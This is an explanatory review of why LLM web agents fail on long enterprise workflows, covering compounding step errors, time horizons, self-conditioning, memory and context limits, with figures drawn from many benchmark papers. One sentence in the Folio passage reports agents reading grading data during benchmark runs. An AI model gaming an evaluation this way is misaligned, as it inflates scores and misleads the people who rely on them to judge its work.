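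The training runs averaged only seven steps, so some of the small model's failures on long workflows must have come from weaknesses that short examples can correct, such as not knowing how to find a page or apply a filter. Most of the L2 improvement was in filtering tasks, where the model completed 14 of 42, up from one. It succeeded on none of the 26 infeasible tasks, down from one, possibly because the training runs contained few examples of an agent correctly giving up.

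Training on short examples did not close the whole gap. Qwen3.5-27B, without that training, beat the trained 9B model by only about two points on MiniWoB and six on L1, but it completed nearly twice as many L2 tasks. Lù and Reddy attribute this to the larger model's greater capacity.

The filtering results also suggest that the step budget distorted the L1 scores. The trained 9B model completed 1.7% of the L1 filtering tasks but 33.3% of the L2 filtering tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 35.0% and 81.0%. L2 workflows should be harder than L1 single operations, but the agents had 50 steps for L2 and only 15 for L1, fewer than the benchmark's own scripts usually needed to filter a list. This evidence is indirect because the two categories contain different tasks, but a low L1 filtering score does not necessarily mean that an agent cannot filter a list.

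### Tickets without a list of steps

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran only Claude on L3, and it completed one of 235 runs (0.4%). They write that the zeros for the other models come from WorkArena++, but that paper tested an older GPT-4o and did not test o1 Mini, GPT-4o Mini or either Llama 3.1 model. The zeros for those four are therefore predictions. They are plausible, because Claude did far better than the other models on L2 and still completed only one L3 run.

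Running out of steps was not the main reason Claude failed on L3. Its runs averaged 25 steps out of a budget of 50, and the average would have been higher if more than half of them had reached the limit. At least half therefore ended early, so a larger budget would not have saved them. Runs can end early when an agent declares a task infeasible or repeatedly answers in the wrong format.

According to jaiswala, who doubled the step budget to 100, GPT-5 completed 11.5% of L3 in August 2025. This was a clear improvement on Claude's single success, although both the model and the budget had changed. GPT-5 scored 58 points higher on L2 with only 50 steps, whereas people had done equally well at both levels.

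Having the steps in the instructions clearly made a large difference to these agents. The need to plan may not be the reason, since L3 also requires more memory and a correct reading of the ticket.

### What could explain the improvement on L2?

The lack of a memory module cannot fully explain the failures of 2024, because GPT-5 completed 69.4% of L2 without one and with a prompt no larger than GPT-4o's. Memory may still matter. The harness copies the model's reasoning into later prompts, so a model can make its own notes by writing down the right facts, and better models may do this more reliably. L2 also requires less memory than L3.

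Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to operate a computer, which is similar to operating a browser, could explain its result. The improvement from training on Gemini's runs makes this more plausible, because it shows that practice on other websites can help on ServiceNow. But if computer-use training had mainly taught Claude to click and type more accurately, Claude should also have beaten o1 Mini on L1. Any benefit was more likely in connecting operations or recovering from errors.

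The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have improved because additional training made it better at reasoning or because its training data included material from the benchmarks. WorkArena's tasks and supporting code are public. Memorizing answers would help little, since values such as names and quantities vary between runs, but a model could learn the procedures for particular workflows.

Several results suggest that such contamination was not the main cause of the gains across models. MiniWoB has been public for much longer, and GPT-4o's score on it did not rise. Claude's near-total failure on L3 is also evidence against memorized procedures, because L3 uses the same workflows as L2. But the harness holds down MiniWoB scores, and an agent can fail at L3 before it reaches the part it has memorized, which weakens both pieces of evidence. The extra training data in Lù and Reddy's experiment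 contained no ServiceNow runs, so benchmark material in that data is unlikely to explain the small model's gain. A direct test would compare scores on the public workflows with scores on new, unpublished ones of similar difficulty.

Keeping the harness nearly constant makes it easier to attribute the improvement to the models, but the scores may understate what those models can do in other harnesses. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark of web tasks, tests GenericAgent alongside harnesses designed for programming, all with a limit of 50 steps. GenericAgent did best with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma4 31B, completing 30.3% of the tasks with each. Among the programming harnesses, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 62.3%. However, the models also differed. GenericAgent ran an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and completed 25.3% with it. Running Opus 5.5 in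 both GenericAgent and Claude Code would show how much of the difference between them comes from the harness.

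## Task length alone: how step errors add up

The simplest explanation for why agents do worse on the ServiceNow workflows than on MiniWoB is that longer tasks give them more chances to make a mistake. This predicts GPT-4o's near-zero score in 2024 quite well, but later that year Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored four times the predicted amount.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent completes each step with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 61% of 50-step tasks. At 95% per step it would complete 8%, and at 90% only 0.5%.

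*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find the task length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s: H = ln(s) / ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, H is about 7 steps when p is 90%, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Once an agent rarely errs, small gains in per-step reliability therefore let it complete much longer tasks. Short benchmarks can hide this progress, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step barely changes their scores.

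The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never corrects an error. Neither assumption is safe for web agents, which see the page again after every action and so have a chance to notice what went wrong.

### Predicting workflow scores from single operations

The published L1 and L2 scores allow a rough test of the formula. L2 workflows are chains of operations like those in L1, so the L1 score can stand in for p. The table assumes four operations per workflow, which is a guess. The last column gives the number of operations that would make the formula match the observed L2 score.

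| Model | L1 score (%) | Predicted L2 (%) | Observed L2 (%) | Operations that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 17.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 42.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after extra training | 51.5 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.4 | 10.1 | 39.1 | 1.6 |
| o1 Mini | 56.7 | 10.3 | 14.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 3.9 |

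The prediction is close for most of these models. For Llama 3, the formula predicts about 0.25 successes in 235 runs, so its zero successes need no further explanation.

Claude is the clear exception. Its L1 score was almost the same as o1 Mini's, so the formula cannot explain its lead over that model, no matter how many operations a workflow contains.

Some of the close matches are also less convincing than they look. Without the dashboard tasks that every model in its experiment failed, Gemini 3 Pro's L2 score would be about 60%, well above the predicted 40%.

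GPT-4o's overall result matches the formula, but its results for some types of workflow do not. For the memorization workflows, most of which need only two operations, the formula predicts 18%, and GPT-4o completed 15%. In the other four categories, it completed none of 187 runs. If each workflow had four operations, the formula would predict about six successes, and the chance of none would be about 0.2%. Either those workflows contain more than four operations, or something other than compounding makes them harder. With six operations, the formula predicts only one success, so completing none would not be surprising.

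### Why the formula fails for Claude

One reason could be that the operations are not equally hard. The L1 score is an average over 33 kinds of task, while a workflow uses only a few of them. An agent that always succeeds at half of the operations and rarely at the rest has a middling average, but it can complete any workflow that uses only the operations it always gets right. This could also explain Claude's lead over o1 Mini.

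Workflows also differ in length, which raises the average success rate because short ones are much easier. If half of the workflows had two operations and half had six, the predicted success rate for Claude would rise from 10% to 18%. But the prediction for GPT-4o would rise from 3% to 9%, three times its actual score, so a different mix of lengths cannot make the formula fit both models.

Recovery from errors is another plausible reason. If an agent repairs a share r of its failed operations, its effective reliability per operation becomes p + (1 − p)r. With four operations per workflow, Claude would reach its observed 39% by repairing about half of its failures, and o1 Mini would reach 15% by repairing about an eighth. Claude's detour around the blocked checkbox in the laptop order shows it could make such repairs, though nobody has measured how often it did. The L1 score already includes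 repairs within a single operation, so r covers only those that come later or need the larger step budget of L2.

### From MiniWoB's steps to a workflow's steps

The same test is possible with browser actions as steps. Claude completed 69.8% of its MiniWoB runs, which averaged 3.7 steps. This implies a per-step reliability of 0.698^(1/3.7), or 90.7%. At that reliability, Claude would complete about 4% (0.907^33.8) of its L2 runs, which averaged 33.8 steps. It completed 39.1%, about ten times as many.

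Part of the error comes from the step counts, which include failed runs. A failing agent often keeps going until it reaches the limit, so the average is higher than it would be for successful runs alone. This cannot explain the whole difference, because the formula gives 39% only if a typical workflow takes fewer than ten actions, and the benchmark's own scripts took 13 to 20 actions just to filter a list.

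A larger problem is that many MiniWoB failures are systematic rather than random. Even the best model in the later tests scored only 77.1%, partly because the agents had no command for dragging. If the other 22.9% of runs were impossible for Claude too, it completed 90.5% of the possible ones, and the prediction for L2 rises from 4% to 40%. The close match with the measured L2 score is probably luck, because a ceiling of 85% would give a prediction of only 16%. MiniWoB scores measure reliability per step too imprecisely to predict success on tasks nine times as long.

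Compounding step errors also cannot explain why GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are less than a point apart on MiniWoB, differ by 29 points on L2. For a task nine times as long, the formula gives success rates of about 5% and 4%. Compounding can turn a small difference into a large one only when both agents rarely fail.

### Benchmarks that report results by task length

A better test would compare success rates on tasks of different lengths within one benchmark. Mo, Bai and colleagues (2026) appear to do this in *EntWorld*, with 1,756 tasks in six business systems, including a customer database and an IT asset register. In every task, the agent has to look something up but not change a record. They report that GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34.0% of tasks under 5 steps, 13.1% of tasks of 5 to 15 steps and 2.7% of longer ones. They conclude that the model struggles with extended workflows.

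These numbers are probably shares of all tasks in the benchmark. They cannot be success rates within each group, because GPT-4.1's overall rate of 47.6% is higher than all three of its numbers, and an overall rate cannot be higher than the rate in every group. For each of the other three models in the comparison, the three numbers add up to its overall score. The best agent, a Qwen model that Mo and colleagues trained for this kind of work, has 17.4%, 16.0% and 23.5%, which add up to 56.9%.

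Even as shares, these figures show little about the effect of length. If the groups contained the same tasks for every model, an earlier version of the trained Qwen agent would have completed at most 26% of the short tasks and at least 51% of the long ones, and there is no obvious reason why long lookups would be easier. More likely, the groups reflect how many steps each agent took, in which case GPT-4.1's low number means only that few of its successful runs were long.

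Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, controlled length more directly by building long tasks out of short ones. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They define a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's detours don't add to it. For the web tasks, they took WebArena tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run and joined several into one request. In one request, the agent must find what customers think of a brush and the costs of the latest canceled order and the latest pending order.

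The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on the web tasks both dropped sharply after only a few tasks were added. Across all lengths, the two models completed 24.1% of 767 web runs. Some of this drop would occur even if the joined tasks did not interfere with each other, because an agent that solves a task in one baseline run may not solve it every time. If its true success rate on such tasks were 70%, the formula would give 34% for three of them together.

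Wang and colleagues give exact success rates by task length only for the robot-arm tasks. The GPT-5 agent completed 92.6%, 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% of the tasks at four increasing lengths. This decline is much steeper than compounding alone would produce. If each short task succeeded 92.6% of the time, a chain of four would succeed 74% of the time. The subtasks evidently interfere with each other. In one printed run, the arm picks up a cube and then tries to grasp a second one without putting down the first. The agent also had to write its whole plan before the arm moved, so it could not notice and correct the problem. Web agents get a new observation after every action, so their success rate may fall less steeply.

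### What the HORIZON failures have in common

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the failed runs, and they conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. However, their published breakdowns are by domain and model, not by task length, so they show which failures were common but not whether the mix changed as tasks grew.

The classifier labeled 74.9% of failures on the web tasks as planning errors, 11.3% as problems with the environment and 6.2% as memory limits. The planning category is very broad and includes choosing a wrong action under a sound plan, and even syntax errors. Both count as ordinary step errors in the compounding formula, so the 74.9% could reflect weak planning, compounding step errors, or both.

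The classifications are moderately reliable. On 40 failed runs, two human experts reached an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the classifier reached 0.84 with one of them. The paper is unclear about which models produced the failures. The text names GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, while a figure caption attributes the same number of failed runs to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

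One of the web runs shows an error that the formula does not describe. The agent had to report the cost of a canceled order and visit the video games section of a shop. It twice opened the order page and left without reading the price. At step 32 it read the price, $365.42, but decided to visit the video games section again before reporting it. It was still going back and forth when the run reached its 60-step limit. The agent kept repeating one mistake, and a higher limit might only have let it continue.

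### Execution when the plan is given

Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge needed for a task, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and the plan was a sequence of those words, given one per turn. In each turn, the model looked up the word's number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

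Sinha and colleagues found that nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time but soon began to make errors. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant reliability of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of the runs to include a mistake. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although even the small ones could do a single step. A model can therefore fail at a long task without lacking planning ability, as the compounding explanation requires.

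However, the chance of an error rose over the run. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy declined by this measure too. The longer prompt or the earlier mistakes it contained could have caused the decline.

To separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers edited the record of the model's previous answers. When every answer in the record was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so prompt length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the researchers put more wrong answers into a record of the same length. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new errors when its prompt contains its earlier ones. Models with over 200 billion parameters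 had little trouble with the longer prompt, but errors in the record still affected them.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did not have this weakness. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards correct results rather than a plausible continuation of the text, and because the models' earlier reasoning is removed from the prompt, so they approach each turn afresh. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Showing it only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

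Reasoning also increased the number of additions that models could do in a single reply. Without it, even the largest models tested could not reliably do more than six. With it, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, all with an accuracy of at least 80%.

Self-conditioning fits several of the ServiceNow failures, in which agents kept treating a false claim from their earlier reasoning as true. But the effect could be weaker on the web than in the addition experiment, because a web agent also sees the current page, which may contradict the claim. In the addition task, the only record of the total is the model's own last answer.

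Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from more realistic benchmarks, using other researchers' notes on each failure. They estimate that a third of the failures on WebShop, a simulated online shop, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because they counted runs in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may also repeat an action because it finds no alternative.

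The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models also cannot explain the L2 scores by itself. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did best, but o1 Mini, also a reasoning model, did far worse than the non-reasoning Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Failure per minute of human work

Steps are an awkward measure of task length because a step can be anything from a trivial click to a difficult decision. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability.

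Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled an agent as having the same chance of failing in every minute that a task would take a human. Under this model, the agent's success rate halves each time the task grows by its 50% time horizon. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 32%, given the noise in the data.

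These results come from 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, so they may not apply to office work in a browser. The tasks also soon became too short for the best models. Most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At a constant failure rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 97% of one-hour tasks. Yet agents score low on the hour-long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of general computer work, so a horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of task.

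Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the rate change during a task. The success rate for a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent would complete about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% at a constant failure rate.

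*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as an agent that becomes more reliable as it works, so the lower estimate does not necessarily mean that agents improve during a task. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every 20 minutes of human time that a hard task requires, and with every three hours that an easy task requires. On an equal mix of the two, the agent completes 46% of one-hour tasks and 32% of two-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant, success would drop from 46% at one hour to 21% at two hours. The failure rate seems to fall only because nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks are on the easier kind.

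Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. An agent with a 50% chance on every task of a given length succeeds twice in a row on 25% of them, while an agent that always solves half of them and never solves the rest does so on 50%. Zhao used repeated runs in METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggest a rising rate, as self-conditioning would produce, but they could also mean that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with actual people.

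Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. On ServiceNow, this would mean stopping a workflow after its first operation, then after its second, and so on, and comparing the success rates. The L1 and L2 scores cannot replace this test because the L1 tasks are not the opening parts of the L2 workflows.

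## Memory: finding an earlier fact in a long interaction history

The longer a task runs, the more history an agent may have to search to find an earlier fact. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* by splitting web tasks in two and inserting unrelated browsing history between the halves. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% when the history reached 150,000 tokens, even though the prompt still contained the record of the first half.

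### A web task in two halves

The tasks come from WebCanvas, a collection of 543 tasks on live public websites. Many no longer worked because the sites had changed, so the researchers ran an agent on the whole collection with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 and kept the 56 tasks it completed. A language model then split each task into two subtasks, which the researchers checked by hand. The second subtask had to omit information the agent could learn only from the first.

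In one example, the agent goes to IKEA's website and filters the home essentials to show items under $10. Later it receives a request to recall that list and add the first three items to its favorites. Between the two requests, the history contains records of other tasks, such as a search for pedicure salons in New York. The browser is still on a salon's registration form, where the last of these tasks ended, so the agent has to work out that it should go back to IKEA.

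For each past step, the history contains the agent's thought, its action, its reflection on the result and the page's address, but not the page itself. This makes it similar to the log of past reasoning used as memory in the 2024 ServiceNow tests. The agent sees the current page as an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

Chung and colleagues found that language models were inconsistent judges of success and sometimes accepted unfinished tasks. They instead used rule-based checkpoints, such as loading a specific page or clicking a particular button. Tasks have an average of 4.5 checkpoints, and a run succeeds only if it passes all of them.

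### The drop in success

Without inserted history, all four models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick) completed between 40% and 50% of the tasks. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini fell from 46.2% to 21.2%, a much smaller drop than GPT-4.1's. The published standard errors imply about 170 runs per condition, probably three attempts at each task, so neither drop is due to chance. Chung and colleagues take o4-mini's result as a sign that reasoning models cope better with long histories, but the evidence is thin because it was the only reasoning model tested.

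Besides lengthening the prompt, the inserted history left the agent on an unrelated website, while an agent without it could continue from where the first half had ended. Some of the inserted records also broke off in the middle of a task. The salon search was stuck behind a pop-up that the agent had not managed to close. An agent that reads this record last may mistake the salon search for its current task, even though its instructions describe a different one. The experiment did not test agents that started on an unrelated page without added history, so it does not show how much of the drop was due to length.

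### Failing to return, and failing after returning

To complete the second subtask, the agent first has to return to the right website. Chung and colleagues recorded whether it did, and the table gives the results as percentages averaged over history lengths. Llama 4's tests stopped at 75,000 tokens, so its row covers only the shorter histories.

| Model | Completed the task | Returned to the site but failed | Never returned |
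|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama 4 | 17.1 | 42.9 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.7 | 37.4 | 40.9 |

Agents that never returned to the original task usually continued the last inserted task. One agent had to find the park map of Six Flags Mexico but kept looking for restaurants on Yelp, because the history ended with a restaurant search.

Among the runs that did return to the right site, o4-mini completed 37% and GPT-4.1 completed 25%, compared with 46% and 44% without inserted history. Most of the drop in o4-mini's success rate therefore came from runs that didn't return, whereas GPT-4.1 also did much worse after returning. The comparison is rough because the tasks in which an agent returns may be easier than the rest.

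Returning to the site shows only that the agent remembered which site to use. In one task, the agent had to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas on Carnival's website. It returned to the site but no longer had the route, so it ran a general cruise search and stopped. The table counts this as a successful return, so the "never returned" column understates how often agents failed to recover what they needed.

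### Loops, slow progress and false endings

Chung and colleagues also classified how each run ended, again in percent:

| Model | Success | Loop | Slow progress | False ending | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 40.0 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

These success rates are higher than those in the previous table. They may include the runs without inserted history, but that would explain only part of the difference, since it would raise o4-mini's average only to about 25%. The shares are therefore best treated as approximate.

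An agent stuck in a loop repeats an ineffective action until it reaches the step limit. One agent was asked to find the English Premier League standings but resumed an inserted request to create a SoundCloud playlist. Creating a playlist requires an account, and the agent kept preparing the same explanation of this problem. Its prompt included advice on breaking out of loops, but the advice rarely helped.

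"Slow progress" covers runs that reached the step limit without looping. The label overstates the progress many of these agents made, since they were searching the wrong part of a site or the wrong site. A higher limit would probably have helped only some of them, such as an agent that had already found the link to a list of board game publishers when it ran out of steps.

In a false ending, the agent stops before the task is complete. One agent was supposed to choose tickets for an event in Boston, but it came to treat finding a Selena Gomez song as its task, found the song and gave itself a score of 10.

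The mix of errors showed no clear trend as the history grew.

### Writing a summary first

As a simple remedy, the researchers then had the model summarize the parts of the history relevant to the current subtask, using a separate request before each step. The harness added this summary to the prompt and kept the full history. At 150,000 tokens, the summaries modestly improved the success rates of Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

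In one task, the agent had to filter a list of guitar tabs by difficulty. Without a summary, it kept working on an inserted task, which was to find reviews of the video game Cyberpunk 2077. With a summary, it returned to the guitar site and applied the filter.

The model wrote each summary from history it already had, so when a summary helped, the agent must have had the information and not used it. In a few runs, the agent had a correct summary and still continued the inserted task.

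The exact success rates should not be applied to other settings. The researchers selected tasks that Claude models could do, and some of the splits are artificial, such as opening a product page in one subtask and looking for the price in the next. They also inserted only irrelevant history. In an office workflow, most of the record concerns the same case, which leaves less to ignore but makes it easier to confuse similar entries. Newer models have since replaced all four tested models.

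### LOCA-bench: the same task with more data

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests newer models on tasks in which the agent builds up a long history itself. The agent uses tool calls to simulated services, such as an email account or an online shop, instead of a browser. In one of the 15 tasks, it compiles a timetable of final exams from course announcements and emails. The instructions stay the same while the number of courses, products or messages grows. The researchers measure the size of this environment by the number of tokens an agent would need to read, from 8,000 to 256,000, and run 75 variations at each size.

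From the smallest size to the largest, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, GPT-5.2 from 72.0% to 21.3% and Gemini 3 Flash from 64.0% to 17.3%. Four open models started between 69% and 79% and ended between 2% and 7%.

Memory explains only part of these failures, because a larger environment also means more work. One agent had to find certain products in a shop that sold more than 200. It stopped after finding no match in the first 100, so the facts it needed never entered its prompt. In another run, the agent failed to carry forward a fact it had seen. It correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

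The harness also dropped the oldest text when a history outgrew the model's context window, so some information was lost. This could have affected Claude Opus 4.5, which had a window of 200,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash's performance also declined, even though its window held more than a million tokens.

At 128,000 tokens, Zeng and colleagues compared several ways of keeping the prompt short. Having the model summarize its history changed no score by more than two tasks out of 75. Letting it write code that called the tools and returned only the final result raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. The code could go through every page of a product list without putting the list into the prompt.

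By August 2026, a stronger model had removed much of the decline. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reports LOCA-bench results for agents using Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. An agent that summarized its history completed 86.7% of the tasks at 128,000 tokens and 65.3% at 256,000. An agent that handled tool results in code completed 89.3% and 85.3%. The paper's own system, Scroll, adds a complete, searchable log of past events to the code-based approach, but it completed only one more task at 256,000 tokens. Most of the advantage over summarizing at that size therefore seems to come from keeping bulky data out of the prompt. Scroll also needs a capable model, since five others completed between 22.7% and 62.7% of the tasks with it at 256,000 tokens.

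### Replacing the history with the current state

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested models without showing them any of the conversation history. In conversations of 100 turns, each message reports changes to something such as a budget or a warehouse's stock and asks a question about the result. For example, the model might be told that a warehouse has received 40 crates of a part and asked how many it now holds.

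With the full conversation in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B answered about 60% of the questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. When the prompt instead contained only the new message and a correct summary of the current state, calculated by a separate program, accuracy over the whole conversation was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. Harder questions alone don't explain the drop, because in conversations where the questions stayed easy, the models scored 10% to 14% after turn 20 with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

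The full history contained every event but did not necessarily state the current stock. The model had to calculate it from all the earlier changes or build on its own previous answers, which might be wrong. The summary gave the model the current stock and also removed the old text and the wrong answers. Şenol therefore treats the result as a test of whether the summary helps, not why. An office agent could use the same remedy where a database already holds the current state, but a summary written by the agent itself may contain errors.

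In a smaller experiment, Şenol tested how models' own earlier replies affect their accuracy, giving them 48 math problems piece by piece over four to nine turns. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% when its replies stayed in the prompt and 90% when it saw only the user's messages. Mistral 7B solved 6% with its replies and 35% without them. Llama 4 Scout also did worse with its replies, but the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Removing the replies also shortened the prompt, but these conversations were already short. The results fit the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, although all the models here were small or old.

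### Context folding and recoverable records

Context folding lets the agent decide which parts of its history to remove. In the system Sun, Lu and colleagues describe in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the agent opens a branch for a subtask, works on it there and returns a short report. The harness then deletes the branch's steps from the prompt and keeps the report.

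The researchers compared three agents built on the same model, Seed-OSS-36B, before and after training. BrowseComp-Plus contains hard research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and SWE-Bench Verified contains real software problems. Scores are in percent.

| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus, before | After | SWE-Bench Verified, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, up to 327,000 tokens | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
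| Summary whenever 32,000 tokens are full | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding, 32,000 tokens at a time | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Before training, the folding agent did worse than an agent that kept its full history. With the same training as the other agents, folding reached 56.7% on the research questions and 56.4% on the software problems, about level with the full history. Adding penalties for doing bulky work outside a branch and for straying from a branch's subtask put folding ahead by 12 of 150 research questions and three of 500 software problems. The evidence is firmer that a trained folding agent can do about as well as one with the full history while using a tenth of the active prompt. When Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 questions into one request, folding's advantage grew with the number of questions.

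Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Folio*, tested a related method in a situation closer to Chung and colleagues' experiment. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro received 15 LOCA-bench tasks in a row in one session, so records of finished tasks piled up. Folio replaces older steps with a short index that the agent can use to look up the original records. With Folio, the agent completed 66 of 75 tasks, compared with 54 for the same harness with ordinary summaries. These scores include runs in which the agent had read grading data (eight with Folio and 11 with summaries).

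The later tasks in these sessions did not depend on the earlier ones, so Folio's result does not measure recall of a fact from a previous task. It does show that a long unrelated history need not hurt performance as much as it did for GPT-4.1, since even the agent with ordinary summaries completed 72%.

### Absent or unused?

In Chung and colleagues' experiment, the agent mostly had the information it needed but did not use it. The inserted text removed nothing from the record of the first half. Failing to write down a needed fact cannot explain the drop, because that fact would also have been missing in the condition without inserted history.

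Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) show more directly that a model can find information and still not use it well, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They placed filler text between a problem and the question about it. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet it answered them with 24.2% lower accuracy than with short prompts. Blank space as filler also hurt several models, though GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points. Length alone may therefore explain a small part of GPT-4.1's 42-point drop, and the competing tasks in its history may explain a larger part, but the two experiments used different models and lengths.

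Information can also be missing altogether, particularly when the agent manages its own notes. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained web agents based on Qwen3.5-9B with different forms of memory and tested them on a subset of WebArena. Agents with a log of their reasoning and actions completed 28.4% of the tasks, those that rewrote their notes at every step completed 32.8%, and those that could only add to their notes completed 36.9%.

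One task was to name the reviewers who praised a product's resistance to fingerprints. An agent wrote down the first name, Rachel, then scrolled to a second matching review and left out Rachel when it rewrote its notes, so its answer contained only the second name. An agent that could add to its notes but not rewrite them gave both names. Rewriting also erased error messages, so agents repeated commands that the browser had already rejected.

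Taking notes is a skill that a model may lack. Without training, the same Qwen model completed 34.2% of the tasks with its full history and 21.8% with only its own notes.

When agents that keep their full history seem to forget something, they usually still have the information but fail to use it, and a larger context window would not fix that. Agents that summarize or overwrite their history may have lost the information. On BEAM, a test with questions about conversations of up to ten million tokens, Lin and colleagues found that replacing the original records with summaries lowered Scroll's score from 73.1 to 19.9.

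## Context limits: pages too large for the prompt, and agents that work without the page

A single large page can fill an agent's prompt even when the agent's history is short. ServiceNow pages are many times longer than MiniWoB pages, and cutting them heavily makes agents fail some tasks they would otherwise complete. But the 40,000-token limit that GPT-4o had in 2024 probably removed very little from these pages. Agents that work without the pages also still fail at more than a fifth of short enterprise tasks.

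### How large the pages are

Drouin and colleagues found that a ServiceNow page has 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML, even after they removed scripts, styles and empty elements. Ordinary websites usually have smaller pages. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) gives HTML sizes for part of Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on public websites. Half of those pages have about 8,000 tokens or fewer, and 95% have fewer than 36,000. The cleaning methods may differ, but the smallest ServiceNow pages seem to be larger than nearly all of the Mind2Web pages.

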